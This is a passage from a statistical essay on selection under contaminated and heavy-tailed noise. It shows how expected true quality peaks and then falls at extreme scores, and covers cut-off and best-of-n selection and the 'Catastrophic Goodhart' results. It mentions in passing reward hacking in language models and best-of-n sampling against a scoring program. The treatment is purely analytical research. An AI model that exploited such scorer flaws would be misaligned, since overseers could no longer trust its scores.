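A peak exists if ln(1/a) exceeds the minimum of the right-hand side. For k = 3 and τ = σ, R is 5 and the minimum is −0.254, at odds of 8.58, so a must be below 1.29, which means ε must be below 0.742. For k = 3 and τ² = 10σ², R is 19/11 and the minimum is 3.14, at odds of 2.23, so a must be below 0.043, which means ε must be below 0.054.

The two thresholds differ so much because scores from contaminated trials are much more informative in the better-measured case. In the noisier case, the expected true value is a tenth of the score for a contaminated trial and half the score for a clean one. In the better-measured case, the fractions are 0.53 and 0.91. Learning that a high score came from a contaminated trial then lowers the expected true value only moderately, and the steady increase in expected true value with score, in both kinds of trial, can offset that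 drop.

The single lowest point also means that the scores satisfying the inequality form one unbroken stretch on the positive side. The curve therefore has at most one peak there, followed by one trough, and then rises along the shallow line. In the standard example, it falls between scores of 4.29 and about 7.5. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a comparable result for the strength of selection. Under general conditions, true reward either moves in one direction as selection intensifies or changes direction exactly once.

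For any k above 1, sufficiently rare contamination produces a peak, because the right-hand side of the inequality has a finite minimum while ln(1/a) grows without limit as ε shrinks. With rarer contamination, the curve moves from the steep line to the shallow one at a higher score, where the lines are further apart and the drop between them is larger. The move also happens over a narrower range of scores, since the odds of contamination multiply by e with each rise of about 1/(δx), which shrinks as x grows. When contamination is rare enough, the drop is too large and too abrupt for the upward slope of the lines to offset.

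Still, a peak can exist without mattering in practice. With τ = σ, k = 1.5 and ε = 0.01, only about one trial in 700,000 scores above the peak, so a team with 2,000 trials would do well by choosing the highest score.

### Bad errors with a power-law tail

Nothing guarantees that bad errors are normal. To allow for other shapes, write m0(x) for the expected true value of clean items at score x and m1(x) for that of contaminated items. As long as V is normal, the same differentiation gives

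m′(x) = (1 − c)·m0′ + c·m1′ − c(1 − c)·(m0 − m1)²/τ².

Suppose the bad noise has a power-law tail, with a density that shrinks like 1/n raised to the power α + 1. The density of contaminated scores has the same tail, and the log-density identity then gives m1(x) ≈ (α + 1)τ²/x far out. If m1 and its slope are small near the peak, the balance is the familiar one, c(x) = s1²/x². With u now standing for x²/s1² and g(x) for the density of contaminated scores, the peak equation becomes

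u/2 + ln(u − 1) = ln[(1 − ε)/ε] − ln[√(2π) · s1 · g(x)].

For a very wide normal, g(x) is close to 1/(√(2π)·s2) near the centre, which gives the original equation again. A power law adds the term (α + 1)·ln x to the right-hand side. That term grows far more slowly than ln(1/ε) as contamination becomes rarer, so the peak is still roughly at s1·√(2 ln(1/ε)).

For example, if ε stays at 0.01 but the bad errors follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10, half of them exceed 10 in size and their variance is infinite. Yet the peak moves only from 4.29 to 4.41, and its height from 1.90 to 1.97. The peak's position depends on how many bad trials score around 4 or 5, and it doesn't matter whether the remaining errors are 30 or 30,000.

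The peak's location follows a different rule if all of the noise has a power-law tail, with no normal component. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse Student-t noise for a true value that lies between a known minimum and maximum. With ν degrees of freedom and scale σ, the noise density falls at a proportional rate that increases until the error reaches σ√ν and then decreases. They conclude that the peak lies between σ√ν above the minimum true value and σ√ν above the maximum, provided the range of true values is no wider than 2σ√ν.

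Radio receivers provide a check on this. *Error correction in interference-limited wireless systems* (2024) considers a transmitted signal of either +1 or −1 in alpha-stable noise, a family with power-law tails when its parameter α is below 2. For a positive received value Y, the log-likelihood ratio, which measures the evidence for +1 over −1, is approximately the smaller of √2·Y/γ and 2(α + 1)/Y, where γ is the scale of the noise. This approximation rises linearly to a peak at Y = √(√2·(α + 1)·γ), then falls in proportion to 1/Y.

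The Cauchy distribution belongs to both families, with ν = 1 and α = 1. For two equally likely signals in Cauchy noise, the expected signal peaks at exactly √(1 + γ²). With γ = 3 the peak is at 3.16, within the range of 2 to 4 that Gui and colleagues' result implies, while the receiver approximation gives 2.91. When the noise is much wider than the signal, doubling the noise scale roughly doubles the distance to the peak. But when contamination is rare, that distance depends on the scale of the bad errors only through its logarithm.

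### Finding the peak from scores alone

The research team doesn't know ε and has few high scores from which to estimate it. In the standard example, about nine of the 2,000 trials should score above 4.29, and about seven of those should be bad.

It is easier to detect that some contamination exists. In *The Sparse Variance Contamination Model*, Arias-Castro and Huang (2018) consider n observations, of which a share ε = n^(−β) comes from a normal with a different standard deviation and the rest from a standard normal. They study when a test can distinguish this sample from n standard normal observations. When β is above ½, so contamination is rare, every test fails in large samples if the contaminating component's standard deviation is below 1/√(1 − β). Above that boundary, checking the most extreme observations is enough to detect the contamination. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*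 (2012), which also allows the rare component to have a different mean, gives the same boundary when the means are equal.

For 2,000 trials and ε = 0.01, β is 0.61 and the detection boundary for s2/s1 is 1.59. The ratio is 7.1 in the standard example, so detection should be easy. It should also be possible with k = 3, where the ratio is 2.2, but the choice of test then matters. With k = 3, contamination raises the variance of the scores from 2 to 2.08, an increase of only 1.3 times the standard error of a variance estimated from 2,000 clean trials. But there is about an 80% chance that at least one bad trial scores beyond ±5.5, and only about 18% of clean data sets contain a score that extreme. The weakness of the variance test here agrees with Arias-Castro and Huang's finding that it has no power against rare contamination of bounded width, although their result is about very large samples.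 With k = 10 and 2,000 trials, the variance rises by nearly 16 standard errors, and a test of either the variance or the extreme scores would work.

Estimating the share is harder, but feasible if the team knows the shapes of both components. Johnstone and Silverman (2004), in *Needles and straw in haystacks*, solve the reverse problem, in which the noise is normal and a small unknown share of true values is far from zero. They estimate the share by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable under the mixture. In one simulation of 10,000 values, they varied the number of non-zero values from 5 to 10,000. Across that range, thresholds based on the estimated share gave errors very close to the smallest that any threshold could achieve. The best threshold rose as non-zero values became rarer, much as the peak moves outwards when contaminated noise becomes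 rarer.

If the team already knew τ, σ and k, it could use the same method to estimate ε with a standard error of about 0.003, compared with 0.0022 if it were also told exactly which trials were bad. An error of 0.003 moves the estimated peak by about 0.11 and the estimate of m(5) by about 0.17. Most of the information comes from trials scoring above about 6, which are almost certainly bad. The team uses their number to estimate the density of bad trials around 4 or 5, assuming a normal shape.

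If the shape of the bad errors is unknown, ε is ambiguous, because we can't tell from the scores how many trials went wrong but had small errors. *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (2012) treats this problem for mixtures with one known component and provides a lower confidence bound for the share of the unknown one. When ε is small, the ambiguity hardly affects the location of the peak. The peak equation contains ε only multiplied by the density of bad scores near the peak, and counting bad trials with small errors as clean hardly changes that product.

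But data are still scarce. In a comparison of estimators, *Semiparametric two-component mixture models under L-moments constraints* (2016) notes that a method built on the properties of the unknown component performs poorly when that component's share is too low. Twenty trials out of 2,000 are a poor basis for such a method.

The log-density identity avoids the need to model the components. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) applies the version for normal noise to a smoothed density, and in a genetic example reduces the largest test statistic, 5.29, to an estimate of 4.09. But *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) notes that the underlying formula is an identity for densities that come from a genuine prior distribution, and a freely fitted density need not come from one. The team has a simple check for this problem. Under its assumptions the slope of m(x) can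 never exceed 1, so a fit is wrong if expected quality rises faster than the score.

Smoothing cannot reveal a later decline if the data contain no mis-scored candidates. Gui and colleagues compare selection with and without a share ε of mis-scored candidates. The same candidate wins in both cases unless at least one of the N candidates is mis-scored, so the winner's expected true value differs by at most N·ε times the range of true values. Therefore, however many candidates someone has tested, contamination could be too rare to show up in them and still make the winner's expected true value fall at larger N.

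With ε = 0.0001, for instance, the team would have an 82% chance that none of its 2,000 trials went wrong. The curve would still peak at 5.87, but hardly any of the trials would score that high, and choosing the top score would usually be safe. In a million trials, however, about 45 would score above 5.87, and about 28 of those would be bad. A team that had learned from its first 2,000 trials to trust the highest score would have no warning of this.

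## What happens far beyond the peak

When the noise is a contaminated normal, expected true value falls after the peak and then rises again, rather than settling at the prior mean. In the standard example, a trial that scored 7 is nearly always a bad one, but bad trials still measure quality, only very imprecisely. Once a trial is almost certainly bad, its expected quality follows the line b2·x, which has a shallow upward slope. Where no source is named, the derivations and figures below are again new calculations.

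### Three phases

The curve first climbs the steep line to 1.90 at a score of 4.29, then falls to 0.077 at a score of about 7.5. After that, it gains about 0.01 per point of score, reaching 0.10 at 10, 0.20 at 20 and 0.99 at 100. It returns to 1.90 only at a score of about 192.

A score of 192 is 19 standard deviations out even for a bad trial, and the chance of one is below 1 in 10^83, so nobody will see one. Of the team's 2,000 trials, about five should score above 7. The highest should score around 19, which predicts a quality of 0.19, so expecting average quality is a good approximation for this team.

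Treating all extreme results as worthless throws away usable information when the bad errors are less extreme. With k = 3, as in Tukey's example, and the other standard numbers unchanged, the curve peaks at a height of 1.89, falls only to 0.73 at a score of about 7, and returns to its peak height by a score of 18.9.

### The tail of the bad errors

With other kinds of bad error, m(x) behaves differently far beyond the peak. Nearly every item there is contaminated, so m(x) approaches m1(x), the expected true value of contaminated items. When V is normal, the log-density identity makes m1(x) equal to τ² times the proportional rate at which the density of contaminated scores falls. If the bad error has a much wider spread than V, that rate is close to the rate for the bad error alone, so m(x) depends on the shape of the error's tail.

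The simplest case is an exponential tail, where the density of bad errors falls like exp(−λn). The proportional rate is then λ everywhere, and the curve levels off at τ²λ. Direct calculation gives the same answer, because among bad trials scoring x, the density of V is proportional to exp(−v²/2τ²) · exp(−λ(x − v)), which is a normal curve centred on τ²λ whatever the value of x. The plateau West found for double exponential noise is the case where τ and λ are both 1.

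For a power-law tail of index α, m1(x) shrinks like τ²(α + 1)/x, so the curve returns to the prior mean. Heavier tails (smaller α) bring it closer to the prior mean at any given score.

Lognormal errors, whose logarithms are normally distributed, have a tail heavier than an exponential and lighter than a power law. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation s, the proportional rate is [1 + (ln n − μ)/s²]/n. This also goes to zero, but more slowly than for a power law because the numerator contains ln n.

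The table gives m(x) for four kinds of bad error, each with a typical size of 10 and equally likely to be positive or negative. Everything else matches the standard example.

| Bad errors | m(4) | m(7) | m(10) | m(20) | m(100) | m(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 1.87 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 9.90 |
| Double exponential, average size 10 | 1.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
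| Lognormal, median size 10, s = 1 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Cauchy, median size 10 | 1.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The four curves are almost the same up to a score of 10 and then separate. At a score of 20, the gap between the highest and the lowest is 0.12, which is small compared with the 1.8 that each curve lost between its peak and a score of 10. So the type of tail determines the limit but makes little difference to the choices this team faces.

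The limits differ because a high score from a bad trial favours higher quality by different amounts under each error distribution. If a trial is known to be bad and its errors are normal, a score of 20 is 1.2 times as likely at quality 1 as at quality 0, and a score of 1,000 is about 22,000 times as likely. With double exponential errors, the factor is 1.105 at any high score. With Cauchy errors, it shrinks towards 1 at high scores and is 1.002 at a score of 1,000. A very high score from a bad trial is therefore weak evidence of quality under Cauchy errors but strong evidence under normal errors, because a normal error that large is much less likely than one just a point smaller.

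### Noise with no separate bad component

Expected true value can rise and fall in this way without any division into good and bad trials. Student's t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom is what results if every trial has normal noise but each draws its own variance at random. In the contaminated normal there are two possible variances, and here there is a continuous range of them. The weighted average of straight lines in Banelli's formula becomes

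m(x) = x · E[τ²/(τ² + S²) | X = x],

where S² is the trial's own noise variance, which the team doesn't know.

A high score suggests a noisy trial, so the average slope drops as the score rises. For t noise with scale σ, the expected value of 1/S² given an error of n is (ν + 1)/(νσ² + n²). Far beyond the peak, nearly all of the score is error, so the slope is about τ²(ν + 1)/x². Multiplying by x gives an expected true value of about τ²(ν + 1)/x, which is the power-law result with α = ν.

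The Cauchy distribution is the case ν = 1. If all trials have Cauchy noise with scale 1 and V is standard normal, expected quality peaks at 0.75, at a score of about 2.5. It is 0.56 at a score of 4, 0.20 at 10 and 0.02 at 100. The peak is much lower and the fall much gentler than in the standard example, where the team switches from one explanation of the score to a very different one. Here its estimate of how noisy the trial was rises gradually with the score.

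### How Bayesians came to reject outliers

Statisticians worked out this behaviour while studying what to conclude when a result conflicts with everything else they know. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti, who noticed in 1961 how strongly the conclusion depends on the tails of the distributions. In 1968 Dennis Lindley suggested replacing normal distributions with heavy-tailed ones to reduce the effect of outliers. In 1973 Philip Dawid gave conditions under which an outlier's influence disappears as it moves farther away, and in 1979 Anthony O'Hagan gave alternative conditions that were easier to check.

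What these results establish is that the distribution of V given the score converges to the distribution of V before the trial. In the language of this literature, the model resolves the conflict by rejecting the observation. The main step takes one line. By Bayes's rule, the density of V given a score of x is

p(v) · f(x − v) ÷ ∫ p(u) · f(x − u) du,

where p is the prior density of V and f is the density of the noise. Divide the top and bottom by f(x). If f(x − v)/f(x) tends to 1 for every fixed v, the top tends to p(v). If the bottom tends to 1 as well, only the prior is left.

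The bottom is the harder part, since the integral includes values of u close to x, where f(x − u) is not small. Andrade and Omey (2013), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, give conditions that deal with this. For a single outlying observation, they require that

- f is bounded, and f(x + y)/f(x) tends to 1 as x grows, for every fixed y;
- the chance that V exceeds x, divided by f(x), tends to 0;
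- E[exp(s|V|)] is finite for some positive s.

The third condition is unnecessary if f falls roughly like a power law, meaning that for every positive y, f(xy)/f(x) stays bounded as x grows, and that f shrinks at least as fast as some negative power of x. Earlier work by Andrade and O'Hagan covered only tails that behave like powers, which excludes the lognormal. Lognormal noise meets all three conditions when V is normal.

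The contaminated normal fails the first condition because f(x − v)/f(x) grows without limit for any positive v. Exponential noise also fails it because the ratio settles at exp(λv). These two cases correspond, respectively, to the shallow line and the plateau described earlier.

When a score is extreme, either the prior on V or the observation can end up being ignored. In *Bayesian surprise*, a 2017 blog post, Thomas Lumley works through the simplest cases. If V is normal and the noise is Cauchy, the most probable true value goes to 0 as the observation goes to infinity. If V is Cauchy and the noise is normal, the most probable true value follows the observation. When both are Cauchy, the distribution of V has two humps, one near 0 and one near the observation. With equal scales, West's straight line for two Cauchy distributions predicts a true value of half the score, which is about the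 least likely value between the two humps.

Rejection in this sense does not guarantee that average quality returns to the prior mean. Suppose that the chance of V exceeding v falls like 1/v^2.5 and the chance of an error larger than n falls like 1/n². At a high score x, the chance that the score comes from a large V shrinks like 1/√x, so the team becomes more certain that the score is an error as x grows. But when the score does come from a large V, V is about as large as x, so its contribution to the average grows like x · 1/√x = √x, and expected quality rises without limit. This can't happen if V is normal, because its tail is too thin.

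### Two results that agree

Repeating a trial that gave a suspiciously good result may not be enough to confirm it. If the prior is normal and the errors are Cauchy, no fixed number of agreeing results will outweigh the prior when they are far enough from the prior mean. Andrade and O'Hagan define the credence of a power-law tail as the power at which the density falls, and the credences of agreeing observations add up. A t-distribution with d degrees of freedom has credence d + 1, so two agreeing results with Cauchy errors have a combined credence of 4. A normal prior, like other light-tailed distributions, has infinite credence, which is more than any fixed number of these results can reach.

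How much a repeat trial raises the estimate depends on how far the score is beyond the peak. In the standard example, a single score of 6 predicts a quality of 0.34. If the team repeats the trial with independent errors and the intervention scores 6 again, the expected quality rises to 3.34, because the chance that both trials went wrong is only 16%. But a single score of 7 predicts a quality of 0.08, and two scores of 7 predict only 0.48. An intervention would need a quality of about 4.7 to score 7 in two clean trials, and such interventions are so rare that two botched trials are the more likely explanation, with a probability of 92%. A third trial would help, as would checking the records for errors such as a misplaced decimal point.

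### When a bad result has nothing to do with the item

The standard example assumes that a bad trial's score is V plus a large error, so the score still depends on V. Some failures produce a score that doesn't depend on V at all, such as when an assistant uploads the data from a different study.

Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2023), in *Posterior Robustness with Milder Conditions*, study a model of this second kind, in which the bad component does not depend on any of the quantities being estimated. They show that this independence makes rejection easier. Suppose bad scores in the trials have the same normal distribution as before, with variance 101, but are independent of quality. The shallow line then becomes flat, and m(x) is x/2 times the probability that the trial was clean, given its score. A score of 7 predicts 0.015, and a score of 20 predicts 0 to many decimal places. The curve returns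 to the prior mean even though no tail is heavy. So the limit depends on what went wrong in the bad trials as well as on how large their errors were.

If the team doesn't know σ, the standard deviation of clean noise, an enormous result could mean that one trial went wrong or that all the trials are much noisier than anyone thought. According to *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (2016), if the model has only normal errors, the estimate ends up between the conflicting sources, with an estimated scale large enough to cover all of them.

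Hamura and colleagues demonstrate the problem with five points that lie close to a straight line, except that the last one has an added error of 100. They use bad errors with a power-law tail and compare two priors for σ. With a prior that puts little probability on very large values, the length of the 95% interval for the line's height at one position increases from 1.24, when the last point has hardly any error, to 1.44, when the error is 100. With a prior that puts more probability on very large values, the length increases from 1.90 to 60.7. They prove that if the bad errors have tail index α and there are L outliers, the outliers are fully rejected when E[σ^(Lα + ρ)] is finite for some positive ρ, given mild conditions on the other priors. Missing this moment condition by a small margin is enough to prevent full rejection.

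This explains why some papers treat even Student's t as too thin-tailed. *Log-Regularly Varying Scale Mixture of Normals for Robust Regression* (2020) replaces it with a mixture of a thin-tailed component and one whose tail is heavier than any power law. When σ is known, as in the standard example, the t-distribution's tails are heavy enough.

### The grey zone

All these theorems describe an observation that goes to infinity. Philippe Gagnon and co-authors, who have worked on outliers in regression, use "grey zone" for observations that are extreme enough to be suspicious but not extreme enough for the model to reject.

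In the standard example this zone runs from about 4 to 7 and includes the intermediate observations that West found difficult. Checking an individual trial is most useful in this zone. The team can assume that a trial scoring 3 went well and that one scoring 8 didn't. At 5.17, where the trial is equally likely to have gone well or badly, finding out which happened would move the estimate up or down by about 1.3.

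### No gain in the limit

Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas reached a similar result in 2023 from a different question. They wanted to know what happens to true value when someone selects ever harder on a flawed measure, and they modelled selection as keeping every item that scores at least t. They announced the result in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* and proved it in a second post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the later paper, restates it as follows. Let V and N be independent, and suppose that

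- V has a finite mean;
- N is subexponential, meaning that for two independent errors N₁ and N₂, P(N₁ + N₂ > t)/P(N > t) tends to 2;
- t^p · P(V > t)/P(N > t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1.

Then E[V | X ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. Selection that is strict enough gains nothing.

The second condition means that when a sum of two errors is very large, it is almost always because only one of them is large. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains why this matters by comparing it with normal distributions. Fewer than 1% of normally distributed values that lie at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5, so a high total most likely combines a moderate amount of V with a moderate amount of N. The same is true of densities that fall like exp(−|x|^c) when c is above 1. When c is below 1, each further point reduces the density by a smaller factor than the last, so a high total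 most likely comes nearly all from one source, which under the third condition is the noise.

The proof splits the possible values of V into four ranges. The paper illustrates them with a cut-off of 25 and boundaries at −4, 4 and 21:

| True value | Why it does not move the average |
|---|---|
| Below −4 | Such values are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error to pass the cut-off. |
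| −4 to 4 | The error must exceed something between 21 and 29. The tail is so flat there that V keeps nearly the same distribution as before selection. |
| 4 to 21 | V and N must both be fairly large, which is much less likely than one very large error. |
| Above 21 | V has a lighter tail than N, so an item is far less likely to pass because of V. |

As the cut-off rises, the boundaries move outwards slowly enough for the tail to stay flat across the second range. p has to exceed 1 because of the last range. An item that passes because of V contributes about t to the average, so the chance that a passing item passed because of V must shrink faster than 1/t. In the earlier example, with tails of 1/v^2.5 and 1/n², this chance shrinks only like 1/√t, so the theorem doesn't apply.

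By contrast, Kwa and Thomas also proved that if P(N > t + 1)/P(N > t) tends to 0, as it does for normal or bounded noise, then E[V | X > t] grows without limit for any V that has a finite mean and no upper bound. Exponential noise falls between the conditions of the two theorems because that ratio stays at exp(−λ). If V is normal, the expected gain in V then levels off at τ²λ as t grows.

A commenter on the first post objected to the word "catastrophic", since ending up with the average is no worse than where one started. Kwa and Thomas replied that they meant "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while it learns another. They added that the result can't be worse than the average when errors are independent. This is because, for any fixed error n, an item passes if V is at least t − n, and the average of V above a threshold is never less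 than the average of V overall.

That guarantee applies to everything above a cut-off, not to items with a particular score. Suppose one faulty instrument caused all the bad errors in the trials, and these were close to +10, with a standard deviation of 1. A trial that scored 8 would then almost certainly have a bad error, and the intervention's quality would be around −1, since a typical intervention tested on that instrument would have scored 10. The expected-value curve would fall well below the prior mean before rising again.

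Without independence, the guarantee fails. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a case where errors average zero at every level of true value, yet stricter selection drives expected true value down without limit because the worst items have the largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a milder example, in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The paper puts the limit of expected true value at 0, but it should be 1, because among items that need a very large error to be selected, those with V close to 1 need slightly less and come to dominate. With either limit, making the errors smaller for the best items turns an unlimited gain into a limited one.

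### What a limit leaves out

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* says of errors that "if it's light-tailed you can go full speed ahead". The standard example has light-tailed errors and the second theorem applies to it, so strict enough selection can raise true value without limit. But the curve doesn't regain its peak height until a score of 192, so the theorem doesn't help with any score the team could get.

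The theorem for heavy tails also leaves open how high expected quality rises and at what score it peaks, though the first post does mention that expected value rises under mild selection before it falls. If one in a hundred trials has Cauchy errors with a scale of 10, expected quality peaks at 1.97 and then returns to 0. If only one trial in 10^20 has such errors, expected quality peaks at about 6.6, at a score of about 13.4, and then also returns to 0. In the second case, no team would ever have a reason to distrust its highest score.

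### Bounded scores

Real errors and scores are bounded. A trial can't report more recoveries than it had patients, and a questionnaire has a maximum score. Bounded errors are not, strictly speaking, heavy-tailed, so a theorem about heavy tails seems irrelevant.

This objection to the limit is correct. Suppose the bad errors follow the Cauchy distribution but can never exceed 100 in size. A score of 105 then proves that the quality is at least 5, and as the score rises, expected true value grows without limit instead of returning to the prior mean. The cap reverses the theorem's conclusion even if the team never observes an error that large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* responds that an error is effectively heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

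The fall in the curve requires less than that, and capping errors at 100 leaves it almost unchanged. Seeing the fall does depend on the scale extending past the peak, since a scale that ended earlier would show only the rise.

A scale with a ceiling can also hide the fall by giving the same mark to every result above the ceiling. If the team recorded every result above 10 as 10, the trials with the top mark would have an expected quality of 0.15. With a ceiling at 4.29, their expected quality would be 0.70, still far below the 1.87 of a trial that scored 4. The ceiling has to be as low as about 3 before the expected quality at the top mark is close to that at the marks just below it, 1.45 against 1.48. About 41 of the 2,000 trials would then share the top mark, and the team couldn't tell them apart.

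Deliberately capping scores at a low level is therefore a crude defence against bad errors, and it works here because true quality is almost never extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a case where it would backfire. Profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, so a trading program with a capped reward would not be rewarded for accounting for the largest gains and losses.

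## Choosing everything above a cut-off, or the best of n

The research team rarely has to judge one trial by its exact score. More often it funds every intervention that scored above a cut-off, or picks only the top scorer. In the standard example, an intervention that scored exactly 4.29 has an expected quality of 1.90, those that scored above 4.29 have an average quality of 0.70, and the top scorer of all 2,000 has an expected quality of 0.19. As before, derivations and figures without a named source are new calculations.

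### The average above a cut-off

The cut-off curve, G(t), is the average of m(x) over all scores above t, weighted by how common each score is. With h(x) for the density of scores, as before, and S(t) for the share of items that score above t,

G(t) = [∫ m(x) · h(x) dx, taken over x above t] ÷ S(t).

Raising t slightly removes the items right at the cut-off and leaves the others alone. Differentiating gives

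G′(t) = H(t) · [G(t) − m(t)], where H(t) = h(t)/S(t).

H is the hazard rate of the scores. Among items that score at least t, it gives the share, per point of score, that score right at t. Because H is never negative, a stricter cut-off raises the average as long as the items it removes are worse on average than those it keeps. G stops rising where it meets m.

That has to happen before m peaks. Nearly every item scoring above 4.29 has a lower expected quality than items at 4.29, so the average above that cut-off is already below m and falling.

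When V is normal, the log-density identity reduces the integral to τ² · h(t), so G(t) = τ² · H(t). The best cut-off is therefore the score at which the hazard rate H(t) peaks, which is 2.93 in the standard example.

| Cut-off t | Trials above t, of 2,000 | Contaminated, at exactly t | Contaminated, above t | m(t) | G(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 164 | 0.4% | 5% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 2.93 | 46 | 1.2% | 17% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
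| 4 | 12 | 6.7% | 60% | 1.87 | 0.95 |
| 4.29 | 9 | 11% | 74% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 7 | 39% | 94% | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 5 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The gap between the curves comes from the difference between the two contamination columns. A trial that scored exactly 4.29 probably went well, but most of the trials that scored above 4.29 didn't. A team that correctly located the peak of m and funded everything above it would get less than half the average quality it could get with a cut-off of 2.93.

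The team could do better still by setting an upper limit as well as a lower one. If it funds the trials that scored between 2.84 and 5.1, it still funds about 46, but their average quality is 1.62 instead of 1.45. This replaces the six or so highest scorers with trials just below the old cut-off.

### Stricter screening and better measurement

Economists have studied the fall in G as a problem for anyone who screens applicants, loans or manuscripts. In *A Bias of Screening*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2019) give the example of a journal whose referees grade 80% of papers correctly and the rest two grades too high or too low, with equal probability. Ten percent of the papers deserve an A−, 40% a B+, and the rest a B− or C+. If the editor publishes only papers graded A or above, 5% of papers are published, and four in five of those are B+ papers graded two grades too high. If the editor also accepts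 papers graded A−, the share published rises to 13%, and nine in thirteen of those are true A− papers.

Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for any bounded true value that varies at all, some noise makes a higher cut-off select items with a lower average true value, and that this noise can be symmetric and independent of true value. They use contaminated noise. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the error is zero except in rare cases, when it is slightly more than 1 in either direction. A cut-off just below 1 admits almost only excellent items, but raising it to just above 1 leaves only items with a positive error, whatever their quality, so the average drops to the prior mean. An online appendix by Lagziel and Lehrer shows that such reversals also exist for unbounded true values with a finite mean. They also show that with bounded errors the reversal can't occur at very lenient cut-offs, because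 the items removed by raising the cut-off slightly are then all below average.

According to *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (2019), lowering the cut-off can even raise the share of accepted items that meet a quality standard, whatever that standard is. This does not happen in the standard example, where lowering the cut-off from 4.29 to 2.93 doubles the average quality of funded interventions but reduces the share with a quality above 3 from 5.0% to 3.7%. A team that cared only about finding something outstanding might reasonably keep the higher cut-off.

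More accurate measurement can also lower the average true value of the items selected when the cut-off is fixed. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, compare selection under the same errors at different scales. When true value and error are independent and normal, shrinking every error in proportion lowers this average only if the cut-off is so lenient that more than about 80% of items would pass without any noise. If the number of places is fixed instead, shrinking the errors this way never lowers the average, whatever the distributions.

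With contaminated noise, this also happens at strict cut-offs. Suppose the team halves every error, both clean and contaminated. If it still funds nine trials, their average quality rises from 0.70 to 1.34. But if it keeps the cut-off at 4.29, only about four trials pass, and their average quality falls to 0.38. Clean errors are now seldom large enough to lift a trial above 4.29, while contaminated errors, which are five times as wide as the spread of true quality, still lift plenty of bad trials above it. A team that improves its measurements should therefore also lower its cut-off.

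### The best of n

Best-of-n selection means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Examples include running 10 trials and choosing the one with the best result, or sampling several answers from a language model and keeping the one a scoring program rates highest.

The expected true value of the best of n, B(n), is exactly the average of the cut-off curve G over the scores the runner-up might have. If we know only the runner-up's score, all we know about the winner is that it scored higher, so its expected true value is G at that score. B(n) therefore can't exceed the peak of G, and it should be highest when the runner-up tends to score near that peak.

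| n | Chance that the winner is contaminated | B(n) | B(n) if all noise were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 8% | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| 52 | 18% | 1.34 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 30% | 1.27 | 1.77 |
| 200 | 50% | 1.03 | 1.94 |
| 500 | 81% | 0.52 | 2.15 |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 0.19 | 2.43 |

Numerical integration puts the best n at about 52. So a team that insisted on backing a top scorer would do much better to throw away 1,948 of its 2,000 trials at random and take the winner of the remaining 52, which has an expected quality of 1.34 instead of 0.19. (Picking the trial closest to 4.29 out of the full 2,000 is better than either.)

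Two opposing effects determine the best n. The first is the gain from a larger field. The highest of n clean scores grows roughly like s1 · √(2 ln n), and the expected true value of a clean winner grows in proportion. The second is the chance that a bad trial wins. Among n trials there are about εn contaminated ones, and each has some chance q of beating the best clean score, about 0.38 when n is near 50. The chance that none of them does is roughly exp(−qεn), so

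B(n) ≈ (τ²/s1) · √(2 ln n) · exp(−qεn).

If n rises by 1%, the first part grows by 1/(2 ln n) per cent and the second shrinks by qεn per cent. They balance when

n · ln n = 1/(2qε).

For the standard example this gives 37, but the exact value is 52. The estimate is low mainly because √(2 ln n) understates how fast the highest of n normal values grows with n when n is about 50. Using the true growth rate gives about 47.

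Without the logarithm, the formula would make the best n proportional to 1/ε. The exact values show how much the logarithm slows that growth.

| ε | Best cut-off | Share of items above it | G at that cut-off | Best n | B at that n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 13% | 0.87 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.93 | 2.3% | 1.45 | 52 | 1.34 |
| 0.001 | 3.91 | 0.32% | 1.94 | 350 | 1.85 |

Making contamination ten times rarer multiplies the best n by five to seven but moves the peak of m by less than one point. A team therefore needs a much more accurate estimate of ε to choose n than to choose a score.

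A known bound on the winner's average error is of little help when the noise is contaminated. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that when K candidates have errors with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the winner's error averages at most s · √(2 ln K). For 52 trials with clean noise (s = 1), the limit is 2.8. The contaminated normal also meets the condition, but only with s set to 10, the standard deviation of its bad component, which raises the limit to 28.

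Virtual screening in drug discovery is a real example with a very large n. A docking program scores how well each molecule in a digital library fits a target protein, and chemists then make and test the molecules with the best scores. The review *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* reports that the best scores improve slowly, with the logarithm of library size, while molecules that score well because of flaws in the scoring (the contamination here) become more likely to appear.

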